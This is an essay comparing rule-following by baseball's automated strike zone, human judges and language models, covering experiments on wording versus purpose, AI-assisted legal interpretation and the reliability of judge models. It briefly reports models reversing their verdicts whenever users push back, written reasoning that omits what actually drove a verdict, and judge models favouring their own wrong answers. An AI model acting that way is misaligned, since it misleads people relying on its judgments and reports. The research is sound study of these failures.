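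Standen, in *Foot Faults in Crunch Time*, an article in the *Pepperdine Law Review*, objects that leniency lets bad rules survive. If a penalty is too harsh in the last minute, the league should change it, but the league doesn't have to when referees quietly correct for the harshness. In the Pine Tar Case, by contrast, the umpires enforced badly drafted rules, and after an uproar the league rewrote them to make removal of the bat the only penalty.

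### A strike zone made of numbers

In 2026 Major League Baseball let a machine overrule its umpires on balls and strikes. Baseball Savant's *ABS Challenges*, a page on the league's statistics site, defines the strike zone used by the Automated Ball-Strike system, or ABS. The top of the zone is at 53.5% of the batter's height without cleats, and the bottom is at 27%. For a player six feet tall, the zone runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The system uses Hawk-Eye cameras to locate the ball as it passes over the middle of the plate.

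A human umpire still calls every pitch. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and Tallarita notes that they must do it at once and without help from the dugout. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players made 10,557 challenges during the regular season, or 4.35 a game. The system overturned 5,686 calls, or roughly 2.3 a game. The 54% overturn rate is not the umpires' overall error rate, because players challenge only the calls they think are wrong.

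Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers, who rarely challenged, 40%. The gap was similar in the top minor league in 2025, where fielding teams won nearly 55% and batters 45%. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on the league's website, suggests one reason: catchers can consider the whole game, while a batter has only a few turns at the plate in which to challenge. The Associated Press reported in *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason* (2026) that batters did better in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams challenged more often.

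Like Rawls's cake-cutter, the machine doesn't need to understand what its rule is for, because people had already thought about what a strike is for. Graber imagined a strike zone defined as the area in which an average professional ought to be able to hit an average pitch. That would be a standard, and an umpire would need to know a lot about hitting to apply it. The league replaced such judgments with two percentages and a camera position.

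But players still have to understand the game to use the machine well. The Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, said they must sense within a second that a call is wrong and also ask, "What's the situation?" A wrong call with the bases full matters more than one with nobody on, and a team that wastes its challenges early can't correct a later call that decides the game. A Tampa Bay catcher called this "its own game inside the game" in the Associated Press' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*.

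Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers with at least 75, but Milwaukee's William Contreras ranked first among catchers in the estimated number of runs his challenges prevented. Contreras won only 57% of his challenges, but he made 185 and won more than any other catcher.

### Which calls resist measurement?

A camera that locates a ball to within a fraction of an inch may not settle a dispute about interference, because the rules can conflict. Blake points to two rules about a runner who is hit by a batted ball. Under the first, he is safe if the ball has already passed a fielder "other than the pitcher". Under the second, he is safe if it has passed an infielder, and the rulebook counts the pitcher as an infielder. When the ball has passed only the pitcher, the runner is out under the first rule and safe under the second. Umpires tend to follow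 the first.

Other rules depend on what a player meant to do. An umpire must decide whether an infielder dropped a fly ball on purpose to get two runners out, and the rules don't explain how to tell. When a fielder without the ball obstructs a runner, the umpire may have to guess which base the runner would otherwise have reached. Under soccer's advantage rule, the referee lets play continue after a foul if the fouled team will benefit, so the referee has to predict how the attack will turn out.

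Graber's best evidence that knowing a rule's text isn't enough also comes from soccer. A player in an offside position commits an offense only by interfering with play or with an opponent, or by gaining an advantage. Graber had worked with officials who could recite this rule but knew very little about soccer, and their calls caused chaos. Part of the problem was that they couldn't tell when a player was affecting the play. But experienced referees who agreed on the facts also made different calls, because they disagreed about what the rule was meant to prevent. Some called offside only if a teammate tried to pass to the player, while others called it whenever he distracted a defender.

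The only obstacle to measuring some calls is that nobody has written down what to measure. Blake noted in 2012 that the rulebook didn't define a check swing, in which the batter starts to swing and stops. By convention, it counted as a swing if the bat crossed the front of the plate. A league could adopt that convention as its definition and install a camera. To do the same for advantage, a league would first have to decide what counts as an advantage in every situation that might arise in a match.

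### Did the machine change what it measures?

The ABS zone differs slightly from the zone in the rulebook. The rulebook zone depends on the batter's stance as he prepares to swing, so a deep crouch makes it smaller, while the ABS zone stays the same however he stands. The rulebook zone also covers the full depth of the plate, so a curving pitch that misses the front and clips a back corner is a strike. ABS checks the pitch only halfway between the front and back of the plate and can call it a ball. These changes make the zone easier to measure and harder to manipulate, and few people would say they defeat its purpose.

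A larger change is to the zone that umpires actually called. Tallarita argues that umpires, players and managers had always negotiated it. Catchers practiced "framing", or catching a pitch so that it looks more like a strike, which the league describes as an art in its glossary. Tallarita thinks a fully automatic zone would turn baseball into a different game. The 2026 system changes the game less, since framing still works on any pitch that nobody challenges.

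Measurement had begun to change umpires' calls before the machine could overrule them. The league already graded umpires with tracking cameras, and until 2025 it excused misses of up to two inches. A new labor agreement cut this to three-quarters of an inch, and players soon complained that everybody's strike zone had shrunk. After the first season of challenges, Houston's manager, Joe Espada, said that batters had become more selective and pitchers had to throw in the zone more. This is one manager's impression, but we would expect it if players adapt to whatever the judge rewards.

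Tallarita's favorite example of what a machine would miss is a pitch from October 8, 1956. Don Larsen of the Yankees was one out from the first perfect game in World Series history, meaning that no opposing batter had reached base. With two strikes, Dale Mitchell didn't swing at a pitch that was, by most accounts, slightly outside the strike zone. The umpire, Babe Pinelli, called strike three. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later praised the call, arguing that a batter with so much at stake has to swing at anything close. Berman replied in an email to Tallarita that Mitchell may have been unwise not to swing, but that this is no reason to call the pitch a strike. Berman seems to be right, at least if the strike zone is a target the pitcher has to hit. In 2026, Mitchell could have challenged the call by tapping his helmet, and the pitch would have been measured.

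The strongest case for an umpire's judgment comes from slower changes in the game. By 1968 pitchers had become so dominant that they allowed an average of 2.98 earned runs per nine innings, down from 3.98 in the years 1947 to 1962. The league responded by lowering the top of the strike zone and the mound pitchers throw from. During the 1970s umpires lowered the top of the zone further, without any change in the rules. If pitchers become that dominant again, the cameras will keep setting the top of the zone at 53.5% of the batter's height until the league notices the problem and changes the figure.

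## Do language models decide by the wording or by the purpose?

Unlike the cameras that measure baseball's strike zone, a language model can read the reason for a rule along with the rule itself. Researchers can therefore vary the facts of a case to see whether the model's verdict follows the rule's wording or its purpose. Their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, models gave weight to a rule's purpose much as people do. In another, the best models applied the law so strictly that the researchers called them formalists.

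### Four rules and thirteen models

The "No dogs" sign is one of four rules that Nunes and colleagues used. The others ban vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule comes with its purpose and the same four kinds of case as the sign. The shoe rule, for instance, is meant to keep the floor clean, so its divergent cases are a visitor in brand-new shoes and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet.

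In the first study, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated how far they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule, on a scale from one to seven. A judge who cared only about the wording would answer seven whenever somebody breached it and one otherwise, so a breach would add six points and defeating the purpose would add none. Every model's ratings instead depended on both the wording and the purpose. A breach of the wording added about three points to people's ratings and between 2.6 and 4.2 to the models'. Defeating the purpose added between 1.7 and 3.2 points to the models' ratings.

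The models might have remembered the answers to half of the cases, which came from an experiment that was already online. Nunes and colleagues wrote the other half after the models' training data ended, for example by replacing a naughty pet monkey with a squawking parrot. Both factors still affected every model's answers.

The researchers had predicted that the old and new cases would produce the same results, but people gave the wording less weight in the new ones (2.8 points against 3.1), and so did all four models. The researchers hadn't intended any difference between the two sets, so the models can hardly have copied this shift from a published source. However, the shift among people was small and only just statistically significant.

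In a follow-up with four newer and cheaper models, the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the scale, so that one meant "strongly agree". These changes affected the ratings, but wording and purpose still mattered in every version, and wording mattered more. The models' average ratings also tracked people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91 out of a possible 1.

Averages can hide what happens when a rule's wording and purpose conflict. Two further studies show these cases more clearly because they required a yes or no answer. Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule had been broken 89% to 98% of the time when a person had breached only its wording, and 18% to 24% of the time when a person had defeated only its purpose, which is close to formalism. Gemini Pro was much nearer to an even split, at 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%. Both factors affected both models' answers,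 but a restaurant owner who used the models to enforce the sign would get quite different results from each.

### Does more thinking help?

The ranges in those figures come from varying an instruction about time. In an earlier experiment, people relied more on a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they had to wait fifteen. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had four seconds or that they must reflect for fifteen. The models produced a single number either way, so the instruction didn't change how long they spent, and a model that had mastered the idea of a rule should have ignored it.

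GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did ignore it. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus shifted partly toward the human response. All four of the newer, smaller models reacted, two as people do and two differently, but these effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions. Some of these results may reflect imitation of published findings. The effects of wording and purpose were much more robust.

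In the last study, five models released by July 2026 judged the cases at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model actually reasons before it answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS, a model with downloadable weights, moved somewhat toward purpose with more reasoning. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaching the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, where 1 would mean that the wording settled every case. People shift in the opposite direction, becoming more literal when they have to wait.

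The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. The reasoning tended to rely on the wording, even when a person had defeated the rule's purpose without breaking its wording, and it seldom mentioned the purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected the verdicts, so the reasoning alone would make the models seem like stricter formalists than they were.

All of these cases make the task easier by stating the purpose right next to the rule. In the Pine Tar Case, the league president had to telephone the people who wrote the rule to learn what it was for. The experiments show that a model can use a purpose it is given, but not that it would look for one or guess correctly if nobody had written it down.

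### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

The evidence that models are formalists comes from simulated courts. Spamann and Klöhn, two legal scholars, asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in an international war-crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent, while law students in a later version responded more to precedent.

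Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored sympathy, like the students. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like a professional judge, and none worked. Posner did not take this as a compliment to the model. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

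A war-crimes appeal is not typical of what judges do, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a car accident instead. Beatrice Parker is terribly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already set her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies, and that determines whether Parker receives $250,000 or $750,000 for these harms.

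The case comes before a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the two states choose between laws differently:

- Wyoming has a rule. The court applies the law of the state where the accident happened.
- South Dakota has a standard. The court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For damages, this usually means the state where both parties lived at the time.

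In the experiment, the accident always happened in one of the two states and the friends lived in the other, so the rule and the standard led to opposite answers. If the accident was in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, a Wyoming court should apply the cap and a South Dakota court should not.

Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, varied the court, the place of the accident and which friend deserved more sympathy (one version has a paramedic, another a drug dealer). Each factor had two options, which made eight versions. They gave 61 federal judges the file, the two sides' arguments, the legal sources and 50 minutes to decide. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same material 25 times for each version, or 200 times in all.

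GPT-5 gave the answer that the designers regarded as legally correct all 200 times. The judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Sympathy had no clear effect on either. Posner and Saran also ran seven other models:

| Who decided | Gave the designated answer | Did better under the rule than under the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No difference |
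| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Yes |
| o4-mini | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Yes |
| 61 federal judges | 52% | Yes, but only 13 judges had the rule |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | No, much worse |

### Were the judges wrong?

Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of the 13 judges gave the designated answer, but only 22 of 48 did under South Dakota's standard. So 26 of the 29 supposed errors were made under the standard, and it is doubtful that the standard has only one right answer.

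South Dakota follows the Restatement, a scholarly summary of American law. It lists several connections between a state and a case, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centered. A comment in it says that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most when the issue is damages. South Dakota's supreme court had twice applied the law of the shared home state, but one side argued that the events in those cases had been spread over several states. One judge in the experiment chose Kansas because the friends had rented the car and crashed there, and Parker had spent a long time in hospital there. Posner and Saran aren't sure that this judge made a mistake, because applying a standard requires an evaluation, which the judge made.

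Discretion can't explain all 26 departures from the standard, though. In 14 of them, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states, because one of them had moved after the accident. These judges got the law wrong, since the court is supposed to consider where the friends lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

Some judges may also have been avoiding the cap. Only 31% applied it, although 46% would have if they had all given the designated answer. Many American judges dislike such caps, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, after the experiment. Two of the judges under Wyoming's rule refused to apply Kansas law and openly relied on a public policy exception. Under the standard, 17 judges avoided a cap they were supposed to apply, and none of their opinions mentioned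 it. A standard lets judges do this without giving an excuse for breaking a rule, because they can cite facts such as the hospital bills and the rental car. But this explanation rests on very few judges, and the differences were not statistically significant.

GPT-4o seems less formalist here than in the war-crimes appeal. All 21 of its wrong decisions came under the standard, and all of them avoided the cap. In seven, it cited the lack of a cap in Nebraska as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. It followed a firm rule every time but leaned toward full compensation when the law gave it discretion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never showed that leaning.

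The experiment has another weakness, which Klerman and Spamann acknowledged. The rule always favored the place of the accident and the standard always favored the shared home, so a preference for the law of the place of the accident can look like respect for rules. GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard every time and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home state in both courts. A judge with the opposite habit would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong, and would wrongly appear devoted to rules. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to add a state with a strict shared-home rule and another whose standard favors the place of the accident.

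We shouldn't read too much into GPT-5's 200 correct answers either, because, as Posner and Saran accept, running one model many times is more like questioning one judge repeatedly than polling 200 judges. They did check whether GPT-5 had memorized the experiment. When asked where the materials came from, it couldn't identify the source and several times attributed them to the wrong law professor.

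### Why both results can be true

Posner and Saran tested whether models judge like formalists or like legal realists, which is a different question from whether they decide by a rule's wording or its purpose. A purposivist would ignore Rodgers's job, just as a formalist would, because whether he is a paramedic or a drug dealer has nothing to do with the reason for Wyoming's rule, whatever that reason is. And a judge who avoids the cap because it is unfair to injured people is not relying on the purpose of a rule about choosing between two states' laws. In Schauer's terms, she has moved from the reason behind the rule to all the considerations in the case.

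Neither court experiment stated the purpose of the law or varied whether applying the law would serve it. As far as anyone can tell, the accident case has no version in which the law's wording and purpose lead to different outcomes, so GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show which one it followed. GPT-5's opinions do contain a little reasoning about purpose. In one of them, it treated damages as a question of how to distribute a loss, and concluded that Nebraska, where both friends lived, had the greater interest in the answer.

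The two sets of experiments also used different questions and prompts. Nunes and colleagues asked whether somebody broke the rule. You can think that the blind guest broke it and still think that the owner should let him stay, so a "yes" doesn't prove that a model would throw him out. Posner and Saran asked for a decision. They also told the model that it was a federal district judge and gave it a long file of legal sources, while Nunes and colleagues told it that it was taking part in a study and gave it a few sentences.

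A new test could combine the two designs. Suppose the file explained that Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened because that state usually has the most at stake, and that the friends crashed a hundred yards inside Kansas on a trip that began and ended at home in Nebraska. The rule's wording would favor Kansas law, but its stated purpose would probably favor Nebraska law. We would learn much more from GPT-5's answer to that case than from another 200 answers to the original.

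Posner and Saran suggest that a model leans toward formalism because it learns from judicial opinions and textbooks, in which judges nearly always claim to be following the law. Posner calls this claim the "official story" of judging. If the cap did influence the 17 judges who avoided it, a model trained on their opinions would not learn that. Posner and Saran also suggest that developers may train models to respect legal rules.

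Language models can recognize purposive judging. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three law-trained annotators label 220 US Supreme Court opinions on fourteen questions, including whether the opinion relied on text or purpose and whether it applied rules strictly or considered consequences. Both were among the five questions on which the annotators agreed most. On those five, pairs of annotators gave the same label between 76% and 81% of the time, and current models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, matched the annotators almost as often.

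The researchers then asked the models to predict how a particular justice would decide a case. With no information about the justice, the models agreed with the majority opinion 91% of the time, so they were nearly always wrong about dissenters. When the models received a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, without the name, their accuracy rose from 9% to 41% on dissents and fell from 91% to 83% on majority opinions. A model can thus set aside its default answer to some extent when given a description of a different way of judging. GPT-4o had resisted that kind of prompting in the war-crimes appeal, but predicting what a dissenter would do is easier than deciding as one.

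### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

Some judges would like to use a model only to interpret wording. In 2024 a US appeals court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a man's insurance policy. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT, though its answer didn't affect who won. He then wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges who look for the "ordinary meaning" of a legal text should consider doing the same, and said he expected many readers to condemn the idea as heresy.

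*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) sets out Newsom's reasons for using language models before criticizing them. Models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, and anybody can use them. Newsom also thought that a well-documented query was probably harder to manipulate than a dictionary. Judges do pick and choose among definitions. In 2022 a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate on public transportation partly by reading "sanitation" as making things clean rather than keeping them clean. She thought that only the second sense could cover masks.

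Under Newsom's proposal, the model provides information about language and the human judge still decides the case, so the judge could use a model that didn't understand what the insurance policy was for. There is some evidence that models could provide this information. Researchers have used them to estimate how many people would call a bus, a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle, and the estimates correlated with the results of a survey of 2,800 English speakers.

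Pruss and Allen are willing to assume that a model could predict ordinary people's answers very well. They object that deciding what a legal term covers is partly a decision about what the law should require, which no survey of real or simulated people can make. For example, a sign in Hart's park bans vehicles, and one dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which would keep a baby stroller out. Somebody who thinks about what people do in parks, or what harm the sign is there to prevent, would let it in. A judge therefore chooses between wording and purpose when she decides whether to ask a model "Is a stroller a vehicle?" or "Would people think this sign bans strollers?"

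In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment": a judge can move a value judgment to another person or another stage of the process, but can't eliminate it. They seem right about hard cases. Easy cases may require very little judgment, because nobody needs a theory of interpretation to decide that a truckload of gravel must stay out of the park. Their objection and Pruss and Allen's also apply to dictionaries, whose editors are also unelected, so a judge who already relies on dictionaries may not be much troubled by one more imperfect source.

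### Does the same question get the same answer?

A language model used as evidence of what words mean should at least give consistent answers. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein examined a dispute over a prenuptial agreement that said a marriage lasted until one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the papers and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Two other scholars had found that an OpenAI model favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and his colleagues tried a later version of the same model, and it favored the first by more than 2 to 1.

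Small changes of phrasing mattered too. GPT-3.5 was twice as likely to fill the blank in "the ___ filing" with "first" as with "second". When the phrase was "the date of the ___ filing", it was five times as likely to choose "second". When the researchers made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 mostly picked option A, whichever filing that was. Newsom encountered a milder form of the problem in a later case, when he asked three chatbots what "physically restrained" means and discussed how their answers varied.

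In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer when the wording stays the same. They wrote 500 hard questions based on real cases, each with two parties and arguments on both sides, and gave each question to a model several times. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other. According to Posner and Saran, some models did this on as many as half of the questions.

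Most of these models are now old, and newer ones seem steadier. GPT-5 gave the same answers in the accident case when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and listed what they were varying. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on language about language, describes work in which leading models were less sensitive than smaller ones to how a legal question was framed. Their answers correlated somewhat with people's, though they could still give an implausible yes or no.

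This reply has merit, but it answers only part of the criticism. The accident case's designers thought the law gave a single answer, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected hard cases. A model could answer the first kind consistently and still answer the second inconsistently. Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 seems to have applied the law of the shared home state very consistently, and it was wrong half the time.

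Arguments, like phrasing, can change a model's answer. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the questions behind two famous Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action. The two models mostly agreed with each other, but both reversed themselves in every case when the researchers replied with standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce. A judge who gives in every time is only agreeing with whoever spoke last. Good judges do change their minds when they hear a good argument, but a competent judge would have considered arguments this familiar before she answered.

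Grimmelman and colleagues add that a reliable method can still measure the wrong thing. Even a well-run survey of people who buy breakfast cereal wouldn't tell you the temperature of the sun. They think people accept a court's decision because the judge worked from the legal sources to a conclusion, and that a model can produce a persuasive opinion without doing that work. The rule experiments give this worry some support, because the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned a purpose that was affecting the verdict. The 17 judges who never mentioned the cap give some reason to worry about human judges too.

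### One reading out of several

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate readings without the discussion that people would ordinarily have. In the trampoline dispute, "landscaping" might mean making a yard look better, looking after its plants or reshaping the ground, and the dispute is about which of these the policy covers. A judge would normally compare the readings, choose one and explain why, and a higher court could then disagree. The chatbot instead gave a confident yes or, with other prompts, a confident no, along with a tidy explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be more worried if every model always gave the same answer.

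In another of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" in 2023, and it asked ChatGPT whether its books did instead of having somebody review each one. The Bible contains passages that might qualify, but a yes or no answer hides that it is a borderline case, which is what a librarian would most want to know.

The rule experiments suggest that models' answers vary less than people's even in simple cases. In the first study, people's ratings of a typical case had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.16 points. The ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had a standard deviation of a little under 0.6, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's temperature to match people as closely as they could. If people disagree about whether the parrot's owner broke the rule, a restaurant that asks one model a hundred times may never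 find out.

Courts also have to settle on one reading. A judge can't rule that the trampoline both is and isn't landscaping, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose too. Some of the collapse also comes from questions that give the model no way to say the answer is unclear. In the study of Supreme Court opinions, Zheng and colleagues let the models answer "unknown" or "hard to say". Every model chose this option more often when the three annotators had split two to one than when they had agreed, and more often still when all three had given different labels.

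One content moderation method makes use of a model's inconsistency by having it judge each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who wrote the policy, since the policy's text is probably unclear. This should work well for the trampoline, and perhaps for the stroller. It would probably miss the guide dog, because "No dogs permitted" and "Dogs are forbidden" mean the same thing, and a model that goes by the wording will keep the guide dog out under both.

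## What goes wrong when a model grades work it does not understand?

Suppose a developer uses a judge model to check a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The developer's guideline is to fail any answer that makes a false claim about the drug the user asked about. A user asks about the side effects of one drug, and the chatbot describes a different drug. The judge writes that the answer missed the question, but passes it because it makes no claims about the first drug.

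The judge identified the answer as useless but passed it because the guideline covered only false claims. The answer satisfied the guideline's wording but not its purpose, like the parrot that the restaurant's sign failed to exclude. The developer can add a rule about answers that miss the question, but someone will still have to anticipate the next gap in the guideline.

### Does a literal judge undercount failures?

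A judge that sticks to a guideline's wording gives a lower bound on the failure rate only when the guideline mostly errs by passing bad answers. Otherwise, the judge could report that 10% of answers failed when the true figure is lower.

Let F be the share of answers that really fail, given what the developer wants. Let a be the share of all answers that really fail but get a pass, and b the share that are acceptable but get a fail. The judge then reports a failure rate of

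M = F − a + b

The number of failures a judge reports is a lower bound on the true number only if the judge wrongly fails no more answers than it wrongly passes. That is plausible when the guideline is to fail any answer that makes a false claim about a medicine, since a user would rarely be happy with such an answer. But if the guideline were to fail any answer that didn't list every known side effect, the judge would fail a short, accurate reply to a patient who only wanted to know whether she could drive, and it might well report too many failures.

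In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, a judge model marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, while human raters marked 28% wrong. In 10.8% of cases the judge failed an answer that the raters accepted, and in only 0.9% it passed one that they rejected. The judge tended to fail answers that agreed with the official answer but left out some detail. This may be too strict for testing whether GPT-4o understands the statute, but about right if somebody has to act on the answer.

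The opposite error, giving credit to worthless answers, can be just as large. IFEval is a popular test of whether a model follows instructions, and a simple program marks the answers by checking things like length and required keywords. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) invented a "model" that outputs the same meaningless string, such as "AAA", whatever the prompt. It scored 17.55, though anyone who wanted to know whether it could follow instructions would have given it zero. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, scored only slightly higher, at 19.72.

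A judge that grades by the purpose doesn't give an upper bound either. If it understands the purpose correctly, it reports F. If it excuses too many answers that break the guideline, it reports less than F. To find out which way a particular judge errs, you have to compare some of its verdicts with those of people who know what the grades are for. You can then use that comparison to estimate a and b, so you no longer need the bound.

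### When the judge can't solve the problem

Mathematics is a good place to test a judge's subject knowledge, because people rarely disagree about which answers are correct. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judge models a problem with two worked answers. The judge had to decide whether the first answer, the second, both or neither was correct. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on grade-school word problems, 74% on a set of multiple-choice problems and 61% on competition problems.

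The four best judges rarely made mistakes when both answers were right, but they had great trouble recognizing when both were wrong. People can often spot a bad step in an argument they couldn't have produced themselves, so one might have hoped the judges would do better.

When only one of the two answers was right, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was sometimes nearly 100% when the stronger model was right, but judges often chose the right answer less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. A judge that can't follow the argument may go by how competent it sounds. Alternatively, a problem that only the weaker model solves may have an unusually tempting wrong answer, which may also mislead the judge.

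To test the first explanation, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts. Some used only the words that appeared in the answers, and others used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. Both kinds predicted roughly 70% to 75% of verdicts. This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the judges ignored the reasoning. Hard problems probably produce longer and messier answers that are also more often wrong, so a classifier could predict many verdicts from style even if the judge had checked every line.

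How much this favoritism matters depends on what the verdicts are for. The large judges reliably identified the better of two models, and a bias toward stronger models can only help with that. But when the researchers used the judges to choose the better answer to each problem, the best judge improved on the stronger model by less than one percentage point on average. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers usually worked better.

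These judges are old, and current models could easily solve most of the problems. I would guess that newer judges have the same difficulty with problems at the limit of their ability, but this experiment can't show that.

### Giving the judge the answer

A developer can make up for a judge's ignorance by supplying a reference answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to write 160 hard questions with full answers, and added 40 questions on math and reasoning. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge could answer from those it couldn't.

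The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when it had to pick the correct one of two answers. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement you would expect by chance.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

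Without help, GPT-4o was a decent judge of questions it could answer and a poor judge of the rest. Giving it its own answers as a reference made it worse on the hard questions, because it was grading other models against its own mistakes. Giving it an expert's answers almost closed the gap between the questions it could answer and those it couldn't. With expert answers, even a small model could outperform GPT-4o working without them. The expert had already understood the questions for the judge, much as people had already done the understanding for baseball's automated strike zone.

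However, the reference has to be correct. The math and reasoning questions came from an existing benchmark with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of those 40 answers were wrong or badly reasoned. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong references, agreement on questions GPT-4o could answer averaged 0.21 across the judges, against 0.46 with no reference. Who wrote the reference mattered much less. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' once a person had confirmed they were right.

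Some judges noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it based on what they already believed. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which swaps in false references on purpose, treats this as a failure because a judge's job is to grade against the reference it is given. This is a divergent case much like the guide dog. If the reference is a company's new refund policy, a judge that overrules it because it remembers the old one is wrong. If the reference is a botched calculation and the grades will decide which model does the accounts, we should be glad that the judge overruled it. The judge needs to know what the reference is for, and it can't learn that by knowing more about accounting.

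### How judges choose when they aren't sure

Judge models also respond to features unrelated to quality. They may favor an answer because it comes first or second (position bias), because it is longer (length bias), or because they wrote it themselves (self-preference). Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, and that giving them an expert's reference answer reduced the difference.

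Better judges seem to have less of these biases, but they still have some. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on pairs of answers designed to mislead them. When the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, the weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts, while four models from the company MiniMax changed about 12% to 15%. A measure of bias toward answers padded with harmless filler fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

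A developer can easily correct for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a tie if the verdict changes, as Krumdick and colleagues did. Asking the same judge several times is less useful. The weakest judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five votes, because it mostly made the same mistakes each time.

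### Does a rubric help?

If a judge lacks criteria rather than knowledge, the obvious remedy is to write the criteria down. Murugadoss, McKenna and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), measured how much this helps. They collected 34 criteria from eight benchmarks and compared four levels of instruction:

1. No instruction. The score is the text's perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds it. Smooth, predictable text has low perplexity.
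2. A general request to rate the quality of the answer.
3. A request to rate it on one named criterion, such as relevance.
4. A full rubric that explains how to score that criterion.

Detailed instructions brought the judges only slightly closer to human ratings, and GPT-4 agreed well with people even without such instructions. For qualities of the writing itself, perplexity alone often matched human ratings better than a basic prompt did. Criteria such as relevance and logical correctness needed larger models.

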